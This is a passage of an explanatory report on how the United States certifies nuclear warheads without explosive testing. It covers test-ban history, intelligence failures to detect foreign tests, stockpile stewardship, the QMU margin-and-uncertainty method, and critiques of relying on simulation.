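# Weapons design without full-scale testing: simulation, AI and the loss of test-based warning

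## What does a full-scale weapons test tell its makers, and what does it tell everyone else?

A full-scale test is a trial of a complete weapon, or a close copy of one, under conditions near those of use. The builders learn from it whether the weapon works. Armed forces rely on such trials because a modern weapon has many parts that must work together in the right order, and engineers rarely foresee every way in which they can fail. Everyone else can learn from a large test that the weapon exists, because the test is hard to hide. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and a long-range missile climbs above the horizon on a hot plume.

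The United States has kept its nuclear weapons but has not exploded a nuclear device since September 1992. Instead, officials certify the warheads, which means they formally state, based on evidence and judgment, that the warheads will work as intended. The evidence comes from stockpile stewardship, a programme of simulation, old test data and smaller experiments. It is not yet clear whether AI could let designers of other weapons do the same, which would leave foreign governments with fewer missile flights and outdoor trials to observe. How much information those governments would lose depends on what each kind of trial reveals.

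### Five kinds of trial

A full-scale test of a nuclear warhead is a nuclear explosion. It is the only way designers can see the whole sequence, from the chemical explosives to the release of nuclear energy, and measure the yield, the amount of energy released. Outsiders can detect the explosion from thousands of kilometres away. The CTBTO, the Vienna body preparing the global test-ban treaty for entry into force, runs a network that monitors shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases (CTBTO, 2026). Within hours of a suspected explosion, every state that has signed the treaty receives its location, time, depth and magnitude. The network may later detect radioactive traces, which can show that the explosion was nuclear.

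Weapons laboratories also run trials that stop short of an explosive nuclear yield. In a hydrodynamic test, explosives drive a substitute for the fissile metal so that designers can study the first stage of a warhead. The test gets its name because metal under such pressure flows rather like a liquid. A subcritical experiment uses explosives and real fissile material but never sustains a chain reaction. Designers learn how the materials move and, from subcritical experiments, how plutonium behaves, but they still have to calculate what the nuclear part of the weapon would do. Outsiders get little beyond satellite pictures of buildings, tunnels and vehicles. In 2023 the analyst Jeffrey Lewis, whose work appears in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, described worrying levels of activity at the Russian, Chinese and US test sites. Such activity could be a permitted experiment,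 preparations for a forbidden one, or maintenance.

Missile flights are much more public. The designers learn whether the stages separate, the guidance works and the part carrying the warhead survives its return through the atmosphere. Much of this information comes as telemetry, measurements the missile radios back during flight, which others may intercept. Infrared satellites can detect the launch, and radars can track the missile's path. The testing country also often warns ships and aircraft to avoid the impact area, which gives observers advance notice.

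A field trial is an outdoor release of a chemical or biological agent, or of a harmless stand-in. Weapons makers run field trials to learn how real weather and terrain affect the material, because a laboratory cannot fully reproduce those conditions. Field trials produce no seismic wave or rocket plume for outsiders to detect, so outsiders depend on photographs of test grounds, on accidents, and on what participants later disclose.

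### Calibration, validation and extrapolation

Designers want a test to show whether the weapon works, and they also want measurements for their simulations. They can use the measurements to calibrate a simulation, which means adjusting it until it matches them, or to validate it, which means checking it against measurements that nobody used to build it.

Car makers face the same problem. Suppose a company crashes two cars of the same model into a wall, one at 40 kilometres an hour and one at 60. Its engineers calibrate their simulation by adjusting the stiffness of the steel and the strength of the welds until it reproduces both wrecks. The match is weak evidence that the simulation is right, because they tuned it to match. Next they write down a prediction for a crash at 50 kilometres an hour, then crash a third car at that speed. If the third wreck matches the prediction, they have some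 validation of the simulation.

The prediction for 50 kilometres an hour is also an interpolation, since it lies between conditions the company has tested. A prediction for 120 kilometres an hour, or for a car with an aluminium frame, is an extrapolation. At the higher speed, metal may tear where it used to bend, and the simulation may contain nothing useful about tearing, yet its output will look just as precise. Two errors that happened to cancel at 50 may also stop cancelling, and the engineers can't detect this without another crash test.

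How far a warhead is from tested conditions depends largely on its design. In *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, the physicist Fetter (1992) thought tests were essential for confirming predictions about designs that extend the state of the art, but unnecessary for maintaining or remanufacturing established ones.

Old warheads that have changed a little are hard to judge. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2008 report to Congress, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, opponents of a test ban argued that many minor modifications would make warheads increasingly different from the versions that had been exploded in tests. Supporters pointed to 12 annual assessments that had found the weapons safe and reliable. Those assessments are evidence, but weaker evidence than 12 independent confirmations, because the assessors had to rely on the untested methods that the opponents distrusted.

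### Why states exploded nuclear weapons

Most US nuclear tests were for developing new warheads. Fetter wrote that nearly every US delivery system received a custom-designed warhead and that each new design took at least half a dozen explosions. He thought most of this was avoidable, since the MX missile, for instance, could have carried the warheads of the older Minuteman III. Fetter was arguing for a test ban, so his view of what was necessary is that of an advocate. His account of why the tests were done is less contentious, and the Congressional Research Service also puts weapons development first among the tests' purposes.

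The public argument for continued testing was that it kept weapons reliable, but the evidence for this is thin. By Fetter's count, only one nuclear test uncovered a previously unknown problem in a stockpiled weapon. In the other cases the laboratories already suspected a fault and used a test to assess it. Two thirds of the problems were design errors, and engineers found and resolved all of those within four years of first production. The laboratories concluded from the same history that they could not keep weapons reliable without testing, because testing had helped to correct a series of faults. Fetter replied that using a test did not prove it was necessary, because in many cases other solutions existed and redesigning the warhead was merely cheaper or more convenient.

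Fetter also distinguished a warhead's reliability, meaning how often it would actually work, from the confidence that the people responsible have in it. Enough tests would measure reliability. Without tests, officials may doubt a good weapon or trust a bad one, and because deterrence depends on belief, the mistake might go unnoticed until deterrence failed. Many designers of Fetter's time said they would trust their own judgment less without explosive tests. Fetter suspected the opposite might happen, since scientists may grow more sure of their theories when no experiment can contradict them. Caspar Weinberger, a former US defence secretary whom the Congressional Research Service quotes from the 1999 Senate debate, said: "The only assurance that you have that they will work is to test them."

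Some tests were meant to make warheads safer. Explosives that do not detonate in a crash or a fire are weaker than ordinary ones, so a warhead must be redesigned to use them, and the new design must be tested. Fetter estimated that extending these explosives to the whole US arsenal would take 4 to 13 more nuclear tests. Other tests exposed military equipment to the radiation of a nearby nuclear explosion, to see what would survive a nuclear war. Some were meant for civil engineering projects, such as digging canals.

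A first test is also a demonstration. Fetter wrote that every nuclear power except the United States conducted its first test as much to inform the world as to check the design. A government that wants others to know it has a bomb will supply the evidence itself, but one that wants to keep its bomb secret has a reason not to test, so outsiders cannot count on a test for warning. South Africa, for example, built several nuclear weapons without exploding any. The political consequences of a first test have also become more serious. Fetter argued that rivals who might have tolerated a rumour cannot ignore an explosion.

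### From the first moratorium to the test-ban treaty

For decades, negotiators could agree to ban only the tests that outsiders could detect. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* traces the effort to ban tests to the 1950s, when fallout from a 1954 US test series made testing a public health issue. In 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that a control network with on-site inspections could identify even fairly small explosions. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom stopped testing for a time, but they never agreed on the number of inspections. By 1963 President Kennedy had lowered his demand to seven a year, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three.

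The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned the nuclear explosions that its parties could monitor without inspectors, those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed underground tests. A US-Soviet treaty of 1974 capped underground tests at 150 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), and a companion treaty of 1976 applied the same cap to explosions for peaceful purposes. The Reagan administration doubted that it could verify either agreement, and they entered into force only in 1990, after negotiators wrote new verification rules.

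Two years later Congress forced a halt with a law that imposed a nine-month moratorium, restricted testing after that, and asked the president for a plan to reach a comprehensive ban by September 1996. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 2 October 1992, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for the test ban. President Clinton kept extending the moratorium. He first considered a temporary treaty that would allow very small explosions, and in 1995 chose a permanent one that would allow none.

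Negotiators in Geneva failed to reach the consensus their forum required to adopt the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international federation of physicians against nuclear war. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later. It bars nuclear explosions for both military and civilian purposes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

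The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) does not define a nuclear explosion. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France agree that it bans any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. This reading is known as the zero-yield rule. It permits hydrodynamic tests and subcritical experiments, however much designers learn from them. It also broke with the older habit of banning only what outsiders could detect, because it covers very small nuclear explosions that the monitoring network may miss.

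Thirty years on, the treaty is still not in force. The CTBTO counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in July 2026, but the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 named states with nuclear technology ratify it. Nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it either. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was mirroring the American position. In the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a group of non-governmental organisations maintains that signatories already have a legal duty not to test. The practical loss is that no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

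The norm against nuclear testing has held up well. The CTBTO counts ten occasions of testing since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before. North Korea is the only country to have tested openly this century.

Governments disagree about whether anyone has tested secretly. The US government alleges that China conducted a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020, and the available seismic data neither confirm nor refute this. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, according to Lederer's Associated Press report, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny.

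### Nuclear tests as warning

Governments have been much better at detecting test explosions than the preparations for them. Outsiders who see the preparations may have weeks or months to protest, bargain or threaten. If they see only the explosion, the device already exists and, unless the test failed, its makers know that it works.

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Five days later, filters on a US Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive traces. Burr (2009) reconstructed the episode from declassified files for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The US detection network had been operating routinely only since that spring, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused its previous 111 alerts. More flights followed, some of them British, and a US Navy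 project found fallout in rainwater. Scientists worked out from the debris that the device was a plutonium bomb and had exploded between 27 and 30 August. President Truman had the first hint by 9 September, in a CIA report that Foreign Policy later published, and he announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

This was superb detection, but it was close to useless as warning. US intelligence had named mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, with mid-1950 as an outside possibility. CIA analysts repeated the 1953 estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion, while other officials were preparing the evidence for the president. Clandestine collectors had obtained details of a Soviet supply of purified calcium, which is used in making uranium metal, but the analysts did not take them into account. In his public *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet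 Nuclear Test* (1949), Truman assured Americans that the government had always allowed for such a development, which was true, although it had not allowed for one that year.

Outside observers cannot always be sure that a nuclear test has taken place. In September 1979 a US Vela satellite, built to watch for nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic. According to Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (2006), more than forty earlier signals of this type had come from nuclear tests. A presidential panel thought it more likely that an object had struck the satellite, but analysts at several nuclear laboratories disagreed, and US intelligence has never settled the matter. Today's monitoring network is far denser and has detected every test that North Korea has declared.

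The South African case of 1977 is the best example of warning that arrived in time. On 6 August a Soviet representative delivered a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, telling President Carter that a Soviet satellite had found what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. Washington had missed them. The United States replied that it had "no evidence" that South Africa was preparing a test, according to the text held by the National Security Archive. Christopher's draft of 10 August, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977), asked Moscow for the site's coordinates and size. Four days later, according to the State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the French foreign minister that US intelligence had confirmed the facility. He urged France, which, like the United States, supplied South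 Africa's nuclear industry, to act.

The pressure partly worked, and South Africa cancelled the test and closed the site. Historians cited by the Nuclear Museum believe South Africa had planned a dry run without a uranium core, because it did not yet have the material for one. Outsiders had therefore detected the programme before it had a usable bomb, which is about as early as test preparations can reveal a programme.

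An interagency assessment of 18 August, as Richelson describes it, found that South Africa might be dissuaded from testing, but only in the short term. Eight months after the site was discovered, *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*, an intelligence memorandum held by the National Security Archive, said it was still far from certain what the South Africans were doing. Closing the site had stopped a test and removed the most visible sign of the weapons programme, but the country went on to build six weapons in the 1980s.

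India shows how easily outsiders can miss test preparations, even at a place they know to watch. Its first test, in May 1974, came without a US warning. A post-mortem in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* found "no sense of urgency" among policymakers about the possibility of a test, and intelligence reporting on it had fallen off in the 20 months before the explosion. In late 1995, US agencies did spot signs of preparation for a test at the Indian test site, Burr (2013) writes, but could not tell whether Prime Minister Rao had approved one. State Department analysts eventually predicted, correctly, that there would be no test.

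On 11 and 13 May 1998 India announced five underground tests. According to Cronin's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* (1998), they appear to have taken US intelligence and policymakers completely by surprise. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* quotes the head of State Department intelligence telling a reporter, "We were all wrong." The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* describes the official explanations for the intelligence failures of 1974 and 1998 as "strikingly similar", so a quarter of a century of improvements in satellites had not solved the problem. Clinton announced sanctions on 13 May, after India had finished its series, and Pakistan began its own tests fifteen days later.

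## How does the United States certify warheads it no longer explodes?

The US weapons laboratories were in their sixth year without a nuclear explosion when India and Pakistan tested in May 1998. In 1995 President Clinton had told the laboratories to report every year on whether the stockpile was still safe and reliable, and Congress later made a similar requirement law. The reports take most of a year to prepare.

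Three laboratories certify the warheads for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the stockpile. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California are responsible for the nuclear explosive package, which has two stages. The first releases the energy that drives the second. Sandia, which has sites in both states, is responsible for the non-nuclear parts that arm and fire the warhead.

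Engineers can test many of Sandia's parts separately, as often as the budget allows, but they can't do this with the nuclear package. *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that some of the processes inside the package occur only in a nuclear explosion, because the processes depend on one another, happen very quickly and reach extreme temperatures and pressures.

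### Inspecting the warheads

Every year, engineers at the Pantex Plant in Amarillo, Texas, inspect the components and sample the materials of at least one warhead of each type, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* (2025). Sandia also tests hardware in a machine called the superfuge, which applies acceleration, spin, vibration and shock at once because hardware reacts differently to them in combination. If the engineers find a fault that could matter, the laboratory opens a "significant finding investigation", which can last years.

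Examining a few warheads a year can show that a material is deteriorating across a whole type, but it is much less likely to reveal a defect that affects, say, one warhead in fifty.

Ageing is the main worry. Designers generally expected warheads to last about 20 years, and by 2006 many were close to 30. GAO noted that materials do not always age gradually, so a warhead that passes inspection one year may fail the next. Replacement parts may also not match the originals exactly, because workers built each weapon more or less by hand and the government has since dismantled some of the production lines.

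### The test archive and the codes

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the U.S. government counts 1,054 U.S. nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, 928 of them at the Nevada site. Some tallies give 1,030 because they leave out 24 tests conducted jointly with Britain.

The test archive is less informative than those numbers suggest. Test crews mostly measured overall results, such as yield, and only a few tests were meant to collect data on the uncertainties in a particular part of the nuclear package. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) reviewed the laboratories' methods in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* for JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. They judged the archive neither broad nor deep enough to support confident statistical conclusions, and thought it would remain so even if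 the United States resumed underground testing.

Designers therefore use the archive mainly to calibrate and check their simulation codes, the programs that calculate how an explosion develops. Where they don't understand the physics well enough to calculate it, they put in adjustable numbers called knobs. They set the knobs so that the code matches important features of old tests, much as the car engineers adjusted the stiffness of their steel. *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2009 National Research Council review that Congress requested, counted four such knobs and described them as the largest gap in the scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

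Matching many different tests with the same settings is harder than adjusting the settings for each test, and it is better evidence that a simulation is reliable. If designers need new settings for every test, they have little basis for predicting how a changed warhead will behave. In 2006, NNSA planned to assess by 2010, and again by 2014, whether one consistent set of models could reproduce data from a representative group of old tests.

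The codes also need very fast computers. In late 1996 ASCI Red, a machine at Sandia, became the first to exceed a trillion calculations a second. El Capitan, at Livermore, reached about 1.7 million trillion in November 2024, so the leading machine's speed grew more than a millionfold in 28 years. With the extra speed, designers can model turbulence in three dimensions instead of one or two, which the National Research Council considered critically important. They can also run the same problem many times with slightly different inputs to see how much the answer changes.

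In 2009 the council found that even the best computers were too small and slow to run the best physics models in enough detail. El Capitan is roughly a thousand times faster than the leading machines of that year, which should have eased the problem. But a faster computer doesn't provide new experimental data, and the council held that comparing a model with experiments is the only way to find out how far it is from reality.

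### Experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion

New measurements come from a few large facilities. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) covers the main ones, most of which are at the three laboratories.

| Facility | Site | What its users study |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility (DARHT) | Los Alamos | X-ray images of a substitute metal while explosives compress it |
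| Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE) | Nevada | Plutonium under compression by explosives, without a self-sustaining chain reaction |
| National Ignition Facility (NIF) | Livermore | Matter at extreme temperatures and pressures, which powerful lasers produce |
| Z Pulsed Power Facility | Sandia | Matter in similar conditions, which large pulses of electricity produce |
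| Annular Core Research Reactor | Sandia | How weapon parts stand up to radiation |

Each type of experiment reproduces only part of the process. Hydrodynamic tests replace plutonium with another metal, and subcritical experiments stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. NIF and Z come closer to the heat and pressure of the nuclear stages. In 2006 GAO wrote that such experiments approached weapon conditions without equalling them, so scientists had to extrapolate. NIF has since achieved fusion ignition, producing more energy from fusion than the lasers delivered to the target. But designers still rely on the codes to combine the evidence into one calculation of a whole warhead.

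The United States had carried out 34 subcritical experiments by May 2024, about one for each year of the moratorium. NNSA wants to reach three a year by the end of the decade. It is spending about $3.3 billion on three construction projects in Nevada that will provide two new underground test beds. The projects are due to be completed between 2030 and 2033.

NIF is nearly 20 years old and Z is nearly 30. NNSA also expects to spend $302 million to keep NIF running until about 2031 and $118 million to do the same for Z. According to GAO, the spending is partly meant to reduce the risk of a catastrophic failure.

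### Peer review and the annual letters

The National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* described how the findings reached the secretary of energy in 2009. The team responsible for a warhead wrote a detailed analysis, and reviewers inside the laboratory checked it at several levels. The reviewers included a red team, with members from the other laboratories and from outside, whose job was to challenge the analysis. The laboratory director then approved the assessment and sent it to the secretary.

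A second group reported to US Strategic Command, the military headquarters in charge of nuclear forces. Its members included retired warhead designers, production managers and senior officers. They reviewed the laboratories' work and the Pentagon's analysis and advised the commander, who reported to the secretary of defence. The two secretaries then wrote to the president about whether the stockpile was safe and reliable and whether nuclear testing was needed.

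Each director must also write separately to the secretary of energy with a personal conclusion, including whether an underground test is needed and whether the tools for judging the warheads are adequate. Sandia's director, Laura McGill, signed her first letter on 22 September 2025, after three independent teams at the laboratory had made their own assessments. Officials would notify the president and Congress of an urgent fault without waiting for the next letter.

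Nearly everyone who can check the calculations has worked in the same small community. The National Research Council considered a suggestion to bring in outside assessors, but concluded that they could examine the laboratories' approach and not analyse the results themselves, because most of the expertise was inside that community. It strongly favoured having Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's warheads, because they use different codes and methods. This gives the two teams a good chance of catching each other's mistakes, but both calibrate against the same archive of past tests, so they could share an error that those tests never exposed.

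### Margins and uncertainties

In the first years after testing ended, the laboratories did a lot of research but had no common way to use it to judge a warhead. Eardley and colleagues recall that many outsiders saw little connection between the research and the stockpile's problems. In 2001 Livermore and Los Alamos began developing a shared method, quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Bruce Goodwin and Ray Juzaitis, who ran the nuclear weapons work at the two laboratories, described it in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*.

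The designers first draw up a watch list of the ways the warhead could fail. They also divide the explosion into stages and define performance gates, conditions the warhead must meet at a particular stage for the rest to go as planned. In a petrol engine, one gate would be the ignition of the fuel. For each gate, the designers choose something to measure or calculate, which in the engine could be the energy of the spark, and estimate the threshold it must exceed.

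They then work out three numbers:

- The margin, M, is the best estimate of the value minus the best estimate of the threshold.
- The uncertainty, U, is how far the true value could fall below its estimate, plus how far the true threshold could lie above its estimate.
- The confidence ratio is M divided by U.

If the ratio is above 1, the warhead should pass the gate even if both estimates are wrong by the full amount. Goodwin and Juzaitis wanted the ratio to be significantly above 1 at every gate, but GAO pointed out that they had not defined "significantly".

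Engineers usually handle errors differently, by multiplying the uncertainty in each input by the slope, which is the rate at which the result changes with that input. In symbols, an error δx in an input x shifts the result R by about (∂R/∂x) × δx. To combine independent errors, they normally square the shifts, add them and take the square root.

This works when the result changes smoothly. Eardley and colleagues use the engine to show where it fails. Once the spark is strong enough to ignite the fuel, a stronger spark barely changes the energy released. The slope there is close to zero, so the ordinary formula would give almost no uncertainty. If the spark is a little too weak, the fuel doesn't ignite at all, a sudden drop they call a cliff. An engineer cannot tell from the flat part of the curve how far away the cliff is, so under QMU the assessors estimate that distance directly. Near the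 cliff, the outcome can also depend heavily on other conditions, such as the temperature or the fuel mixture, and may depend partly on chance.

### A worked example

In an invented example with arbitrary units, a gate has a threshold of 100 and the best estimate of the warhead's value is 120, so the margin M is 20. If the true value could be up to 5 below the estimate and the true threshold up to 3 above 100, the uncertainty U is 8 and the ratio M/U is 20/8 = 2.5. In the worst case, the warhead would reach 115 against a threshold of 103 and pass by 12.

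Some years later a part has aged and the best estimate has fallen to 114, so M is 14. The assessors also know less about the aged material than about the new material, so U has grown to 12. The ratio is now 14/12, or about 1.2. The warhead still passes in the worst case, but only by 2, so it could fail if the assessors have slightly underestimated U.

The weapons laboratories could try to reduce the uncertainty, U. If experiments on the aged material cut U from 12 to 7, the ratio of margin to uncertainty would rise back to 2, even though the warhead had not changed.

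They could also replace the part. This might restore M to 20, but nobody has exploded a warhead containing the new part, so it would add uncertainty. If U rose to 14, the ratio would be only about 1.4. Eardley and colleagues warned that changes meant to increase a margin can have this effect, and that assessors should never look at M or U alone.

If neither approach worked, the assessors could ask the armed forces to accept a narrower range of operating conditions, since the estimate has to cover the least favourable conditions in the range. They could also report that they need a nuclear test.

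The laboratories have used this method to make decisions. Designers can decide when to replace a warhead's gas bottle by tracking how the ratio changes as the gas ages. Los Alamos applied QMU to the W88, a submarine missile warhead that had a small margin from the start because its designers wanted a high yield for its weight. The analysis led to two design changes that the laboratory expected to increase the margin. Los Alamos also credited QMU with letting it close a nine-year-old investigation.

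What the ratio means depends on how U is defined. If the 12 in the example is an absolute limit on the error, the aged warhead is certain to pass. If it is one standard deviation of a bell curve, the warhead has about a 12 percent chance of failing at that gate, and if it is two standard deviations, about a 1 percent chance. In 2009 the National Research Council found that the laboratories had not agreed on a definition. If large errors are more common than a bell curve implies, the ratio has to be much higher to give the same assurance.

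M has more than one definition. Eardley and colleagues defined the margin as the difference minus U, while acknowledging that others did not subtract U. By their definition, the new warhead in the example has a margin of 12 and a ratio of 1.5, and anything above zero counts as a pass. Anyone comparing ratios from two laboratories has to know which definition each used.

### What the reviewers found

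The reviewers thought the method was sound but unfinished. JASON called it highly promising in 2005, and GAO took a similar view in 2006. The *Summary* of the National Research Council's 2009 review called QMU "a sound and valuable framework" and urged the laboratories to use it more. The council also said that nobody could certify a warhead with QMU alone, and that the older methods of inspection, experiment and investigation would always be necessary.

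In practice the laboratories had made little progress in applying QMU. For the 2007 annual assessment they explicitly applied it to only one performance measure for each warhead, the one they assumed to be most important. A Sandia representative told the council that the laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized". Yet the year before, NNSA had told GAO that QMU was already in effective use. GAO was sceptical of how the agency measured progress. NNSA had declared the method 10 percent complete at the end of 2004, but its officials could not show how they measured this progress.

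The three laboratories also used QMU differently. GAO found that Livermore concentrated on likely failures and was comfortable calculating a single ratio for an important one. Los Alamos organised its work around gates and preferred not to give a single ratio, partly because the Pentagon might think the method was more formal than it was. Officials at both laboratories said Sandia didn't really do QMU, since it could test its parts hundreds of times and use ordinary statistics. Sandia officials disagreed, saying they could not afford that many tests and had to certify parts for the conditions of a nuclear explosion without being able to reproduce those conditions.

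GAO wanted the laboratories to agree on a technical approach, while NNSA argued that two laboratories reaching the same answer by different methods gave more confidence than one. Three years later, the council welcomed different ways of estimating uncertainty but asked for common definitions and written guidance, which were still missing.

Experts use their judgment at almost every step. They decide which failures go on the watch list, where the thresholds lie and how large the uncertainties are. The National Research Council concluded that QMU would depend on judgment for the foreseeable future, although some designers had feared it would push judgment aside. A failure that nobody has thought of has no gate and no ratio, and the council found that the list of gates was incomplete.

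The laboratories do not combine the ratios into a single probability that the warhead will work. An NNSA advisory panel said in 2004 that it had seen no evidence of a method for doing so, even in principle. A single probability could also mislead. Suppose analysts put the chance of success at 90 percent. If the reason is that uneven manufacturing has left one warhead in ten defective, firing two gives a 99 percent chance that at least one will work. If instead the warheads are practically identical and the analysts are unsure about a property of one material, there is a 10 percent chance that every warhead of that type will fail, and firing a second doesn't help. The National Research Council, which devised this example, urged the laboratories to report the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The second kind is far more serious for a government that relies on its weapons for deterrence.

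Eardley and colleagues proposed judging the experts by their record. They guessed from informal conversations at the laboratories that about 24 US tests, or roughly 2 percent, had gone unexpectedly wrong. They had not gone through the records and suggested that an outside historian should. They thought the rate probably overstated the risk for today's warheads, which designers had tested and analysed more carefully than earlier ones. This is reasonable, but the experts who made that record regularly saw explosions confirm or contradict their predictions, and designers who joined after 1992 have not.

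Certification therefore depends partly on keeping good designers. The council warned in 2009 that the number of good designers would fall unless the laboratories had enough worthwhile projects and experiments to attract them. In 2026 GAO found that NNSA still had not fully worked out what its future scientific workforce would cost. The agency had collected estimates from its sites but considered them unreliable and had no plans to analyse them further.

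### The latest official position

On 13 May 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the laboratory heads and the commander of Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile as reliable, using only non-explosive tests. He added, "I think our arsenal is ready to go," according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Air Force Times' *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* reports that the commander gave senators a similar assurance in March. At the May hearing, Senator Jack Reed said the laboratory directors and NNSA's head had found no technical need for testing for 25 consecutive years, according to *US Senate warns of China's nuclear capabilities hours before Xi-Trump summit*, on the website of CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

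Wright would not rule out a test, because the president might want one for other reasons. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued in August that suspected secret Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing. His argument does not depend on any fault in an American warhead.

The Congressional Research Service reports that current policy is to be ready to explode a weapon from the stockpile, with limited diagnostics, within 36 months of a presidential order to test. With so few instruments, designers would learn whether that weapon worked but gain little new data for their simulation codes.

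## How well can simulation predict what has not been tested?

In *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* (2019), John Hopkins and David Sharp, two physicists who worked at Los Alamos, make the most careful public case against relying on simulation. They accept that stockpile stewardship has taught scientists a great deal about how the weapons work, but argue that nobody has shown that this knowledge can replace a nuclear test, and that nobody can show it without testing.

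### The argument and the replies

During the testing years, simulations generally differed significantly from test results until designers calibrated them. The calibrated codes were good enough for comparing design options, which was mostly interpolation, and designers then checked the final design with a nuclear test. The laboratories now calibrate more against non-nuclear experiments, but they accept a simulation of a warhead only if it also reproduces that warhead's old nuclear tests. Nearly all of those tests used newly built devices, so the codes' predictions for aged warheads have almost never been checked against a nuclear test.

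Defenders of stewardship reply that today's warheads differ only slightly from those tested in Nevada, so the codes have to extrapolate only a little. Hopkins and Sharp want this demonstrated, not assumed. A small change can have a large effect on a weapon, because the processes inside are strongly non-linear and several small changes can act together. Designers also had to get a high yield from a small, light warhead, so a minor defect can seriously degrade its performance. The laboratories' answer is quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which works only for the failures on their watch list.

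The warheads have also changed. They have aged, and engineers have replaced parts to counter the ageing and made other modifications, for instance to make a part easier to manufacture. Defenders say that the government could rebuild a warhead to its original specification or withdraw any type that develops a fault. Hopkins and Sharp agree that rebuilding would work in principle. In 2019, however, the United States could rebuild warheads only in very small numbers, and it was not ready to run the tests that would show whether the copies were faithful. If it withdrew faulty types instead, the makeup of the arsenal would depend on which types deteriorated. Inspectors can find a change in a component, but they need a simulation to work out how it affects the yield, and Hopkins and Sharp doubt that simulation.

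The last step in their argument is the hardest to answer. They don't deny that scientists could one day write a code that predicts nuclear performance, but they ask how anyone would know that it did. Non-nuclear experiments can provide some confidence, but in their view only a record of correct predictions about today's warheads would provide enough, and scientists can't start that record without exploding some of them. They also argue that the standard of proof has slipped from direct evidence that a weapon works to a lack of evidence that it doesn't.

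Defenders of stewardship point out that since it began, no fault has come to light that only a nuclear test could resolve. Hopkins and Sharp reply that the inspection programme has not always had a high priority, and that some serious problems were found only because of a nuclear test. Fetter counted only one test that uncovered an unsuspected problem in a stockpiled weapon, which suggests that such surprises were rare, but his count covers a period when the weapons were young.

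Hopkins and Sharp are right that nobody can validate a prediction about a whole aged warhead without exploding one, but a realistic number of tests may not meet their standard either. If each test could only confirm or contradict a prediction, designers would need about 150 correct predictions in a row to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 50 would be wrong. At the average US rate from 1945 to 1992, about 22 tests a year, that would take nearly seven years. Ten correct predictions in a row would show, with the same confidence, only that fewer than about one in four would be wrong. In practice designers would learn faster, since a well-instrumented test produces many measurements, but after only a few tests they would still rely heavily on judgment.

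### How the fusion codes missed ignition

Outsiders can't compare the weapon codes with the weapon tests, because the government keeps most of the details secret. The best public trial of the related physics is laser fusion at Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF). Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which blow away the outside of a small capsule of hydrogen fuel and drive the rest inwards. The aim is ignition, which means getting more energy from fusion than the laser delivered. According to Laser Focus World's *LASER FUSION*, the models behind these experiments grew out of work on thermonuclear weapons, and physicists had to scale them down to the size of the capsule.

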